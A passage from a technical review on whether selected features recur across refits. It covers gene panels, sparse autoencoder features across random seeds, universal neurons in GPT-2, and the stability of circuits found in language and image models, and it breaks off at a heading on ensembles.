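The closest refit contained only 23 of the panel's 50 genes. On average, a panel gene ranked in the top 50 in 7.4 of the 20 refits, and none did so in all 20. Two refits typically shared about nine of their top 50 genes. A selection count kept four genes at a 70 percent threshold and usually none at 90 percent. An analyst with an empty list could not tell whether the data contained no stable signal or the threshold was too high.

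Each refit had its own test patients, so the gene lists could have differed because the patients did. To check this, Bensmail scored one model on two separate groups of 40 patients, and the two top-50 lists shared about 47 genes. Lists from two different models scored on the same 40 patients shared about ten, so the models themselves relied on different genes. The results were nearly the same on a second version of the data that other researchers had processed independently.

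Longer lists appeared to agree much better, with two 500-gene lists from different refits sharing about 366 genes. Bensmail attributes this to the length of the lists, but two random lists of 500 from 22,835 genes would share only about 11. More likely, each boosted-tree model uses far fewer than 500 genes, and the software fills the remaining places with unused genes in the same order every time. This would also explain why the average gene in a 500-gene panel appeared in only 3.5 of the 20 lists. If this explanation is right, researchers who report agreement between long lists should first check how many of the genes have scores above zero.

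The reconstruction performed slightly worse than the original, with an average AUROC of 0.81 compared with 0.85. AUROC measures how well a model ranks cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the original processing steps may be missing from the public record. The reconstruction is also only one workflow, so it can't show how common such disagreement is.

### Markers without proof of causation

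The evidence about grids comes from one dataset and one type of penalty. Bensmail did not test the lasso, in which genes enter and leave the model as the penalty changes. The percentages for strong-penalty and weak-penalty genes are based on 11 and four genes, respectively. Many analysts choose a single penalty by cross-validation before they explain the model, and Bensmail did not measure how often that choice would favour one set of genes over the other. Bensmail has filed patent applications on the framework used in the study.

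There is also no list of true causes to check the panels against, as there was in the simulations that tested Stabl and similar methods. Bensmail instead searched for outside evidence on the 24 genes most typical of strong or weak penalties. For six of them, other studies had found a consistent difference in protein levels between tumours and normal tissue, and all six differed in the same direction in Bensmail's data. Five of the six were strong-penalty genes, including *HMGCS2*, whose protein is lower in colorectal tumours than in the normal lining of the bowel. For five other genes, the published results conflicted or varied between tissues, and for the remaining 13, Bensmail found no suitable evidence.

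The conventional grid therefore left out at least one gene that independent evidence supports as a cancer marker. To find out whether the lower level of HMGCS2 contributes to the cancer or results from it, researchers would need an experiment like the gene-silencing tests in heart muscle cells.

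## Sparse autoencoder features that recur across seeds

Researchers also count how often features recur inside neural networks. They find these features by training a second network on the first network's activity, and each training run produces its own list of features.

### How an SAE extracts features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it represents every token by a list of numbers called an activation vector. In OpenAI's GPT-2, this list has 768 numbers. A single position in the list often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to rewrite the vector as a sum of directions, hoping that each direction corresponds to one concept.

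An SAE turns an activation vector h into a list of coefficients z and then rebuilds the vector from them:

z = σ(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = b_dec + Σ_j z_j · d_j

Each d_j is a direction of length 1, and the nonnegative coefficient z_j gives the strength of feature j on that token. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error ‖h − ĥ‖². An SAE usually has many more features than h has entries, but the function σ sets most coefficients to zero. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest coefficients for each token. An older type, ReLU with an L1 penalty, adds λ · Σ_j z_j to the training loss, which pushes coefficients to zero much as the lasso does.

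Researchers measure a feature's importance to the model by ablating it. They set its coefficient to zero, pass the altered reconstruction to the later layers and record how much worse the model predicts the next token.

### Matching features from two seeds

An SAE's features come in no particular order, so researchers match features between SAEs by comparing their directions. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Most studies count two features as the same if their cosine is at least 0.7, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to a given feature would typically have a cosine of about 0.15 with it. Still, two directions with a cosine of 0.7 match only loosely. They are 46 degrees apart, and their shared component accounts for only 49 percent of the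 squared length of each.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seed. They paired the features one to one with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They did this once for the decoder directions d_j and once for the encoder weights. They counted a feature as recurring if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

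Only 30 percent of the features recurred in an SAE with 131,000 features on Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, compared with 42 percent in a smaller SAE on a smaller model, Pythia 160M. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia 160M, about 35 percent of the features in each had no match in the other eight. Recurrence fell as they made the SAE larger or let more features be active at once, and rose with longer training.

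Some of the unmatched features still had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A written description predicted its activity well, although its cosine similarity with its partner in the second SAE was only 0.10. A feature's absence from another run is therefore weak evidence that the pattern is absent from the model. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE usefully divides up a model's activations but does not provide a universal list of the features the model uses.

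### Why recurrence might identify real features

In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should aim for recurrence and measure it routinely. A random seed can produce features that appear in only one run, so a feature that appears across many seeds is more likely to reflect a stable pattern in the activations.

A theorem from earlier work on sparse representations shows that, under ideal conditions, the dictionary of features is essentially unique. Suppose that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most k directions from a true dictionary, and that two different combinations of k directions never give the same vector. Then, with enough suitable data, any two dictionaries that rebuild the vectors perfectly, using at most k features per vector, must be the same apart from the order and scale of their features.

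The theorem's guarantee relies on a great deal of data. With n features, it covers a particular set of k · C(n, k)² vectors, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. For 16 features and k = 3, that is 940,800 vectors. For 16,384 features and k = 64, a common size, it is more than 10³⁶². The theorem shows that recurrence is possible in principle but can't guarantee it for an SAE on a language model.

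Song and colleagues generated 50,000 vectors from 16 known directions. A TopK SAE recovered the directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE, and agreement between seeds tracked agreement with the known directions. On language model activations, TopK SAEs from different seeds reached an average cosine similarity of 0.80. This average is not comparable with the 30 percent of features that Paulo and Belrose found to recur across seeds, because an average can be high even when many features fall below the 0.7 cutoff for a match.

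Other studies of language models did not find an advantage for TopK over standard SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found more recurrence with the L1 penalty than with TopK, and so did the two later studies that tested both. The results may differ because Song and colleagues set k to the true number of active directions in their synthetic data, while nobody knows that number for a language model, or whether there is one.

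Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a related result that the features of SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge if, among other conditions, every best solution to the training problem contains the same features. That condition assumes much of what a recurrence count is supposed to test. Important features can fail to recur if the training objective has many equally good solutions, and unimportant ones can recur if it favours one solution for reasons unrelated to the model.

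### Reappearance across 96 SAEs

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often individual features recur across seeds. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and k = 64. They used the same activations in the same order for every SAE, so only the initial weights differed. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. Dividing that count by 95 estimates the feature's reappearance probability, which is the equivalent of a selection frequency.

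The average was about 0.75, and most features were near the top or bottom of the scale. Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature stable if it reappeared at least 95 percent of the time and unstable if it did so at most 5 percent of the time. Depending on the experiment, 45 to 52 percent of features were stable and 8 to 10 percent were unstable.

They then masked random groups of features by setting their coefficients to zero. Because unstable features are active on only 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones, they masked four unstable features for every stable one. The unstable group was therefore active about 1.6 times as often in total, but masking the stable group still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. The coefficients of stable features reach high values more often, and the comparison did not adjust for this,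 which may explain part of the gap.

The two groups also seem to respond to different things. Many unstable features respond to fragments such as "Tro" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often respond to whole phrases or grammatical roles. In descriptions written by a language model, the word "substring" appeared for 39 percent of unstable features and 11 percent of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared for 4 percent of unstable features and 32 percent of stable ones.

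A control experiment supports the idea that recurrence reflects something the model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs in the same way on a GPT-2 with random weights, and very few features were stable. Many of the random network's features still received high scores for their automatic descriptions, so those scores didn't reveal that the network was untrained.

### Features that vary within a shared subspace

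An unstable feature has no close match in other SAEs, but the unstable features as a group may still span the same subspace in each SAE. A group of directions spans the subspace made up of every vector you can get by scaling and adding them. Many different groups can span the same subspace, just as many pairs of axes can describe positions on the same map.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable directions concentrate in fewer dimensions than the stable ones. Their effective rank, which measures how many dimensions a group of directions effectively spans, was 59 to 65 percent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80 percent for equally large groups of stable directions. The main dimensions of one SAE's unstable directions also captured other SAEs' unstable directions nearly as well as its own. If each seed had produced unrelated noise, these dimensions would have captured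 their own SAE's unstable directions clearly better than those of other SAEs.

Gerasimov and colleagues show how this can happen in a simulation with 100 true features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them confined to a single plane. TopK SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run. Directions from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs recovered the plane itself much better than chance. Several directions could serve equally well, as with the near-copies that split the lasso's selections. The researchers caution that this mechanism may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

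If a subspace recurs across seeds but the features in it don't, the activations contain a real pattern, but how the SAE divides it into features depends on the seed. A feature's low reappearance probability is therefore evidence against treating it as a unit, but not evidence that its region of activation space is unimportant.

### The most important features can recur least

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the most important features recurred least in several models, the opposite of what might be expected if recurring features matter more on average. They trained TopK SAEs with different seeds on a middle layer of ten language models and ranked the features by how much ablating each one raised the model's prediction loss.

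In five of the models, the 50 features with the largest effects recurred at a rate of 5 to 11 percent, compared with 47 to 63 percent for the whole dictionary. (The first range is 4 to 13 percent in the paper's detailed results.) The table shows five of the ten models. Its second column gives the share of activation variance that lies along a single direction, the first principal component.

| Model | Variance on one direction | Recurrence, whole dictionary | Recurrence, top 50 | Top 50 after removing that direction |
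|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 48% | 6% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 97% | 47% | 5.5% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 66% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 63% | 6% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70% | 58% | 92% | 94.5% |

The explanation has five steps and involves massive activations, which are extremely large values that language models produce on a few tokens, often the first in a text.

1. The activation vectors of these tokens nearly all point in the same direction, v. Because they are so large, v accounts for most of the variance, and training rewards the SAE mainly for rebuilding it accurately.
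2. On such a token, the activation is approximately a · v for some large number a. One feature that points along v could rebuild it exactly.
3. Two features on either side of v could do so too. Let u be any direction perpendicular to v, and let the features be cos θ · v + sin θ · u and cos θ · v − sin θ · u. If each has the coefficient a/(2 cos θ), the parts along u cancel and the sum is a · v.
4. A TopK SAE limits how many features are active but not how large their coefficients are, so it has no reason to prefer one solution over the other. There are infinitely many choices of u, and each seed settles on its own. Features built from two perpendicular choices of u have a cosine of cos² θ, which can be close to zero.
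5. Ablating one of the two features breaks the cancellation and leaves a large error along u, which disrupts the model.

Suppose cos² θ is 0.1, so both features are mostly perpendicular to v. Delisle and Tan's formulas give the following squared errors.

| Features ablated | Total squared error | Part of the error perpendicular to v |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| One | 2.5a² | 2.25a² |
| Both | a² | 0 |

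Ablating one feature of the pair causes two and a half times as much error as ablating both. The error is large because the other feature is left in place, so it is a poor measure of what the ablated feature contributes on its own.

Real SAEs use more than two features for this. Delisle and Tan found 38 to 106 partly aligned features, which they call tiles, in each dictionary. Tiles make up about 1 percent of the features and recur at most 2.6 percent of the time. The few features that point almost exactly along v recurred in every run.

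Two experiments support the explanation. In four models, removing only the part of each top feature that is perpendicular to v, which leaves v intact, reproduced 88 to 100 percent of the damage. In GPT-2, ablating the top 50 features one at a time raised prediction loss by amounts that add up to 4.8 nats, but ablating all 455 features in a broader group aligned with v raised it by only 2.4 nats.

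In Qwen-2.5-7B, ablating the whole group did more damage (7.7 nats) than the separate effects of the top 50 added together (5.5 nats), because that model depends heavily on v. Deleting v from its activations raised the loss from 2.6 to 8.4. v is a property of the language model, so it doesn't depend on the SAE's seed. It is an extreme case of a subspace that recurs and matters even though the features that rebuild it don't reliably do either.

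### Correcting the ranking

Delisle and Tan's main correction, called bypass, removes v from the activations before training the SAE and adds it back to the reconstruction. Bypass raised the recurrence of the top 50 features to between 73 and 99.5 percent in the models where the top features had recurred less than the rest. With bypass, the ten most important features in every model recurred at 1.4 to 2.0 times the rate of the whole dictionary, so importance predicted recurrence at the top of the ranking.

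For an existing SAE, researchers can instead drop the features that are partly aligned with v from the ranking. This excludes at most 4 percent of features, and the 50 most important remaining features recur at rates of 77.5 to 96 percent. The rule uses only a feature's angle to v, not whether the feature recurs, so the result isn't built into the method. In a related test with crosscoders, which are SAEs that reconstruct two sets of activations at once, removing v raised the recurrence of the top 50 features from about 3 percent to between 83 and 93 percent. Removing a random direction made no difference.

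### Reconciling the two studies

The findings of Gerasimov and colleagues and of Delisle and Tan are compatible partly because they describe different groups of features. Gerasimov and colleagues drew features at random from the stable and unstable groups, while Delisle and Tan examined the features ranked most important. In GPT-2, the 50 most important features recurred at a rate of 5.5 percent, but the 300 most important recurred at 60 percent, above the 47 percent for the whole dictionary. Across all features, the rank correlation between importance and recurrence was between 0.11 and 0.19 in every model. This correlation is positive, as the masking experiment would suggest, but too weak for recurrence to be a good guide to a feature's importance.

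This can't be the whole explanation, because a few dozen tiles could dominate an average as well as a ranking. When Delisle and Tan separately ablated the top 50 features in their SAEs for GPT-2, the effects summed to 4.8 nats. With the aligned features excluded, the effects of the new top 50 summed to only 0.65 nats. A random sample of several hundred unstable features would probably have included some tiles and done visible damage when ablated. So tiles were probably rarer or weaker in the SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained.

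The reconstruction scores support the same conclusion. Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.6 percent of the variance in GPT-2's activations, because nearly all of it lay along v. Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs explained 89 percent. Since SAEs reconstruct v almost perfectly, v could have accounted for at most 89 percent of the variance in their data, and probably accounted for much less.

The difference in layer is unlikely to be the reason. Delisle and Tan used layer 6 of GPT-2 and Gerasimov and colleagues used layer 7. In Pythia-160M, a similar model, the share of variance along v falls only from 92 to 91 percent between those layers. Larger differences in layer do matter. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where v explains 11 percent of the variance, the top 50 features recurred at 96 percent without any correction.

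The choice of tokens and the preprocessing are more likely reasons. In GPT-2, leaving out the first token of each text reduces v's share of the variance from 97 to 4 percent. When the features of the same SAEs were ranked only by their effect on later tokens, the recurrence of the top 50 rose from 5.5 to 70 percent. Delisle and Tan used passages of at most 128 tokens, so first tokens made up a relatively large share of their data. Gerasimov and colleagues used web text and divided the activations by their standard deviation, and either choice could have reduced the influence of v. Neither study tested this directly.

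The ablation method also matters. Both studies set coefficients to zero, but Gerasimov and colleagues did this to many features at once, which can remove tiles together with some of their partners. Delisle and Tan also tried replacing each active coefficient with another positive value of the same feature. The top 50 then recurred at 83 percent in GPT-2, but still at only 27.5 percent in Pythia-1.4B. Setting each coefficient to its average gave rates as low as setting it to zero. The GPT-2 result therefore depends heavily on switching features off or nearly off, while the Pythia-1.4B result is more robust.

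Researchers who trace how a model performs a task often start from the features with the largest ablation effects. In a model with massive activations, many of these features could be tiles, and another seed would produce a different list.

### Similar directions with different effects

So far, a feature has counted as recurring if another SAE contains a similar direction. But two features can point the same way and be active on different tokens, so removing them could affect the model differently. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether removing matched features has similar effects in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two image-processing networks. Li ablated a feature, separately ablated its match from another seed, and compared the changes in the network's output on the same images. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most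 25 percent of the squared size of the first change.

| Network and layer | Matched pairs that passed | Pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 | Share of those pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 512 of 2,560 | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 1,338 of 2,560 | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, smaller SAE | 70% | 2,016 of 2,560 | 89% |

The shares in the second column are low partly because the Hungarian algorithm pairs every feature with another, even when the match is poor. No pair with a cosine of 0.7 or less passed in these settings. But 11 to 41 percent of the pairs that most studies would count as recurring also failed. No pair passed when Li matched features with randomly chosen partners or with features from SAEs whose directions stayed random.

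Li's formula for the difference at the layer itself shows why 0.7 is too low a threshold for this purpose. Let c be the cosine of the two directions, ρ the cosine between the two features' coefficients across all tokens, and r the ratio of the sizes of those coefficients. The squared difference between what the two features contribute, relative to the first contribution, is

1 + r² − 2rcρ.

The best possible value of r is cρ, which gives a difference of 1 − c²ρ². To keep the difference at or below 0.25, the cosine c must be at least 0.87, even if both features are active on exactly the same tokens. With a cosine of 0.7, the difference is at least 0.51. Li fitted thresholds to predict which pairs would pass, and the threshold for the decoder cosine was 0.96.

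Comparing contributions at the layer predicted the outcome better than comparing directions. It was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, while the fitted cosine thresholds were wrong for 57 to 86. It also takes little compute because it doesn't run the later layers. However, one pair that agreed closely at the layer still had clearly different effects on the output, and the difference persisted on a new set of images.

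Li also tried to imitate a feature with a weighted combination of all the features in the other SAE, but this rarely helped when the match with a single feature was poor. Two SAEs can therefore span similar subspaces and still be unable to reproduce the effects of each other's individual features, because those features are active on different tokens. These results come from image networks and SAEs with an L1 penalty, so the percentages may not apply to TopK SAEs on language models.

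### Whether raising recurrence improves function

Researchers have found several ways to make SAE features recur more often, but the features don't always become more useful as a result.

Bypass has the best evidence of a functional benefit. Replacing a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction increases loss, and Delisle and Tan found that bypass made this increase 44 percent smaller in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.6 to 11 percent smaller in eight other models. They also tested whether editing five features could make a model prefer "are" to "is" when the subject of a sentence changed. Editing features from the original top 50 never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B, although ablating those features greatly damaged the models. With bypass, the edits succeeded 7, 37.5 and 2 percent of the time, and excluding the aligned features from the ranking worked about equally well.

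The success rates of these edits also stayed nearly the same when the researchers replaced the chosen features with their matches from an SAE trained with a different seed. No method worked in Pythia-160M, and in Gemma-2-2B the success rate was about 64 percent with or without the correction. Automatic descriptions of the top features became more accurate in five models and less accurate in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

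A penalty on the size of the coefficients raises recurrence without removing v. A pair of tiles needs coefficients totalling a/cos θ to rebuild what a single aligned feature rebuilds with a coefficient of a, so the penalty favours aligned features. In GPT-2, a penalty of 0.3 raised the recurrence of the top 50 features from 6 to 95 percent, while the reconstruction error and the number of active features changed by less than 1 percent. But the number of partly aligned features also rose, from 65 to about 1,300, and they still made up 73 percent of the top 50. They recurred because the penalty led different seeds to similar solutions. High recurrence can therefore reflect the training objective as well as the model.

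A very strong penalty can raise recurrence while harming function. In Pythia-1.4B, the strongest penalty raised the recurrence of the whole dictionary from 62.5 to 93 percent, but only about eight features were then active on each token, and the SAE's unexplained share of the variance outside v rose from 23 to 54 percent. Gerasimov and colleagues found a milder trade-off. With the L1 penalty, 81 percent of features were stable, compared with 52 percent for TopK with a similar number of active features, but L1 explained 83 percent of the variance, compared with TopK's 89 percent. Starting one feature along v also made the top features in GPT-2 recur more often and the reconstruction slightly worse.

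In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) penalized the SAE's weights instead of its coefficients. In a small model, Pythia-70M, the share of features that recurred rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent. Much of the gain may come from having fewer features. In the SAEs with k = 40, only 1,699 of 16,384 features remained under the penalty. At those rates, the number of recurring features rose from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would learn similar ones, but they did not test this. Paulo and Belrose's finding that features of smaller SAEs recur more supports the idea.

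The penalty also appeared to make features better for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations to change what the model writes. A language model judged 13.0 percent of attempts successful with the penalty and 6.3 percent without it. But these rates include only features with a valid description, which the researchers obtained for all 300 features sampled without the penalty and 185 of the 300 sampled with it. If steering with the other 115 had always failed, the success rate with the penalty would have been 8.0 percent, and the difference from 6.3 percent could easily be due to chance.

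Pooling features from several SAEs raises recurrence by selecting for it directly. Gerasimov and colleagues merged near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 features most likely to reappear and trained the new dictionary briefly. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE, whereas a dictionary of the features least likely to reappear did worse than one trained from random weights for the same short time. On standard benchmarks, the pooled dictionary's scores rose slightly for detecting a concept from a single feature (0.656 to 0.673) and for the accuracy of automatic descriptions (0.818 to 0.850). They fell slightly on two tests of targeted edits (0.269 to 0.258 and 0.107 to 0.090). Pooling therefore improved recurrence with little loss of performance, but it did not clearly make the features more useful.

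Training on more data can also raise recurrence while barely changing how well an SAE performs. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with different amounts of data and compared their features with those of an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The share of features with a strict match was 2 percent at 5 million tokens and 29 percent at 50 million. But the SAE trained on 5 million tokens came close to the one trained on 500 million in reconstruction and in detecting concepts, and targeted edits did not consistently improve with more data. More training also doesn't remove all instability. In the GPT-2 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8 percent, even after 10 billion tokens.

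## Agreement across independently trained networks and repeated explanations

The SAE experiments changed the SAE's random seed but kept the same network. Researchers can also retrain the network from new random weights and check whether the same parts appear again.

### Neurons that recur across language models

A language model has layers of neurons between its attention layers. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, for every token. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that respond to the same tokens in five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. For each neuron in one model, they used activations on 100 million tokens to find the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four. They averaged the four correlations and subtracted a baseline obtained by randomly mixing the neurons within each layer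 of the other models. They called a neuron universal if the difference exceeded 0.5.

Only about 1.3 percent of the neurons in a medium-sized GPT-2 (1,253 of 98,304) and 4 percent of those in the small version were universal. Most had clear meanings. For example, one was active almost only when the previous token contained a comma. Universal neurons also tended to have larger weights than others in their layer, which Gurnee and colleagues took as a sign of importance because training penalised large weights. Removing the neurons is a more direct test of their importance.

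Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, set the outputs of universal neurons to zero in small GPT-2 models. This changed the models' predictions much more than zeroing non-universal neurons did, but the paper doesn't explain how the comparison neurons were chosen. It also reports that removing all the non-universal neurons, about 94 percent of the total, changed the predictions very little. A model that lost nearly all its neurons should fail badly, so this result is hard to accept as described. The effects were largest in the first layer, so a fair comparison has to match neurons by layer.

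In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) paired neurons from two separately developed models, Pythia-160M and GPT-2, and kept a pair if each neuron was the other's closest match. This gave 2,672 recurring neurons out of 36,864 in Pythia-160M. Setting them to zero raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, far more than setting 2,672 other neurons, chosen at random from the same layers, to zero. They repeated the random draw five times.

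This is good evidence that, in a small model, recurring neurons matter more than others on average. It doesn't show that recurrence reveals more than simpler measures would. Dravid and colleagues matched the controls on their distribution across layers, but not on weight size or how often they were active. Since universal neurons tend to have large weights, an analyst might have found many of the important ones by looking at the weights of a single model.

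### Why important features might recur

Dravid and colleagues also propose a theory of why recurrence could track importance. Suppose that a network has N neurons but more than N features to represent, so that some features have to share neurons. Rank the features by how much they help reduce the training loss, and let the importance of the feature ranked r be proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1. Let s_r be the strength of feature r, relative to everything else, in the neuron that represents it most cleanly. The theory assumes that training maximises

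Σ_r r^(−β) · log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ_r s_r ≤ κN,

where κ is a constant. The solution is s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features ranked above a cut-off r₀, and zero for the rest.

If two networks learn the same features but mix the less important ones differently, the correlation between their cleanest neurons for feature r is s_r/(1 + s_r), which simplifies to 1 − (r/r₀)^β. The most important features therefore recur most reliably. With β = 2 and r₀ = 1,000, the correlation is 0.99 for the feature ranked 100th, 0.75 for the one ranked 500th and 0.19 for the one ranked 900th.

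"Important" here means useful for reducing the training loss. A misleading cue that predicts the training labels well would also rank highly and recur for the same reason. Features beyond the cut-off are spread thinly across many neurons, so a network can represent a feature without having a neuron for it that recurs across models.

The theory predicts that the number of recurring neurons grows as N^(1/β), more slowly than the network. In language models with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, the measured exponents were between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has only about four times as many recurring ones, so they make up a smaller share of the larger network.

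### Circuits as statistical estimates

Researchers also search for circuits, which are subnetworks that perform a particular task, such as making a verb agree with its subject. A circuit consists of connections, called edges, between the network's components. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that a circuit is estimated from a sample of inputs, much like a list of selected genes.

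1. Run the model on an input, replace what passes along one edge with its value from a corrupted version of the input, and record how much the output changes.
2. Average this score over many inputs.
3. Keep the edges with the highest average scores, subject to rules about size and connectedness.

In GPT-2, the standard deviation of an edge's exact score across inputs was often about half its mean. With a popular approximation that saves computing time, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The average can still be reliable if it is taken over enough inputs. When the standard deviation equals the mean, for example, averaging over 100 inputs gives a standard error of 10 percent of the mean. The circuit becomes unstable when many edges have average scores within about that error of the cut-off, as happened with the breast cancer gene lists.

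To measure the instability, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard repeated the search on 100 bootstrap resamples for three tasks and three models. They compared circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit. The average was 0.56, a value at which two circuits of equal size share about 72 percent of their edges. The average was 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for reworded prompts, although the rewording tests left out one of the three tasks.

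The analyst's settings could matter even more. When one Llama model had to name a later year than the one in the prompt, one choice of settings gave a circuit of 28 edges and another gave a circuit of ten, with only three edges in common. Yet the two circuits disagreed with the full model on 19 and 20 percent of inputs. On the other two tasks, the circuits for this model disagreed with it on at least 69 percent of inputs. Low overlap between circuits that fail this often is weak evidence about whether several good explanations exist.

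The paper tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable if the average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. This would be a useful check on sampling error, but a biased scoring method could also pass it. The paper also distinguishes instability, which more data might fix, from non-identifiability, where several explanations would fit equally well even with unlimited data.

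### Several circuits that do the same job

In a very small network, researchers can check every possible circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute whether two binary inputs differ. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its answers perfectly. They then interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. They counted two explanations as different even if they only placed the same algorithm in different neurons, which inflates the total. Still, none of the networks in their wider tests had exactly one interpretation.

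Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can enumerate a language model's circuits this way, but researchers can test whether its different circuits are interchangeable.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, compared circuits extracted for a copying task. The model sees a sequence of unrelated words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to predict the next word. They varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixture. They extracted three circuits for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, or 75 in total. In the largest model, the average overlap (Jaccard index) was 0.385 between two circuits from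 the same condition and 0.366 between two from different conditions.

They then grouped the edges by how many of the five conditions they appeared in and tested each group.

| Edges left intact | Result |
|---|---|
| Those found in all five conditions | 14 to 71 percent of the full circuit's accuracy, lowest in the largest model |
| Those found in most conditions | At least 99 percent in the four larger models |
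| Those found in one condition only | No correct answers |
| Those found in all five, plus those specific to one condition | Accuracy 12 to 76 percentage points higher than with the first group alone |

Edges that recurred in most conditions were therefore enough to perform the task, but a threshold of 100 percent would have discarded much of what the model needs. The edges found in only one condition did nothing on their own, yet adding them to the edges found in all five improved performance a great deal, while adding random edges improved it very little. The single-condition edges also helped in the other conditions almost as much as in their own, so they were not specialised for rare or common words.

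Bayat Makou and colleagues explain that a model can often route the same computation through several pathways, and that small differences in the data determine which one the search algorithm keeps. As in vote-splitting between correlated features, an edge can have a low count because another edge can replace it. The main evidence comes from one simple task and one search algorithm, although a smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results. In a control experiment with small networks that did use different components for two rules, the same tests detected the difference.

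### Why networks can agree on the wrong feature

Separately trained networks that differ only in their seed share everything except their random choices, so their reliance on the same feature is not fully independent evidence that the feature matters.

Suppose a network has a 95 percent chance of relying on a feature if it is a genuine sign of disease, and a 5 percent chance if the feature has no value and the network uses it only by an accident of its seed. If two networks both rely on the feature, the odds that it is a genuine sign rather than an accident rise by a factor of 19 × 19 = 361. But the feature could also be a shortcut, a cue that goes with the disease in the training data but has no medical connection to it. If networks also have a 95 percent chance of relying on a shortcut, the factor is 1, and agreement among any number of networks doesn't change the odds that the feature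 is a genuine sign rather than a shortcut.

Networks may even tend to learn shortcuts. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Harshay Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. Either half was enough to determine the label, but the networks relied on the digit, which was simpler, and ignored the photograph. Averaging several networks did not reliably correct this kind of bias.

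D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that models differing only in their random seeds performed equally well on ordinary test data but differently on altered data. Such disagreement can reveal that the training data left a choice open. But if the training method favours one option, all the networks can make the same choice even when the data would have allowed another.

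Networks can predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, which clinicians usually can't do, so hospitals can't always detect a shortcut by inspecting the images. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) trained three networks for each task. The first learned to predict the diagnosis from data in which diagnoses were unevenly distributed between the sexes, the second learned to predict it from balanced data, and the third learned to predict the patient's sex. For each network, they divided the images into regions, ranked the regions by attribution score and took each region's median rank across all test images. If the regions rank similarly for the network trained on unbalanced data and the sex predictor, the first network may be using sex as a shortcut.

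Achara and colleagues applied this method to fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, and hair colour in photographs of faces. The correlations between the rankings were stable across seeds and changed with the strength of the link between sex and label in the training data. Reducing the influence of the suspect regions also narrowed the gap in accuracy for the worst-served group. They note that the evidence is correlational, since two networks can use the same region for different reasons. But the results show that attributions linked to a shortcut can recur across seeds. They detected the shortcut by comparing the networks with others trained on different data or for a different purpose.

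### What an ensemble makes consistent

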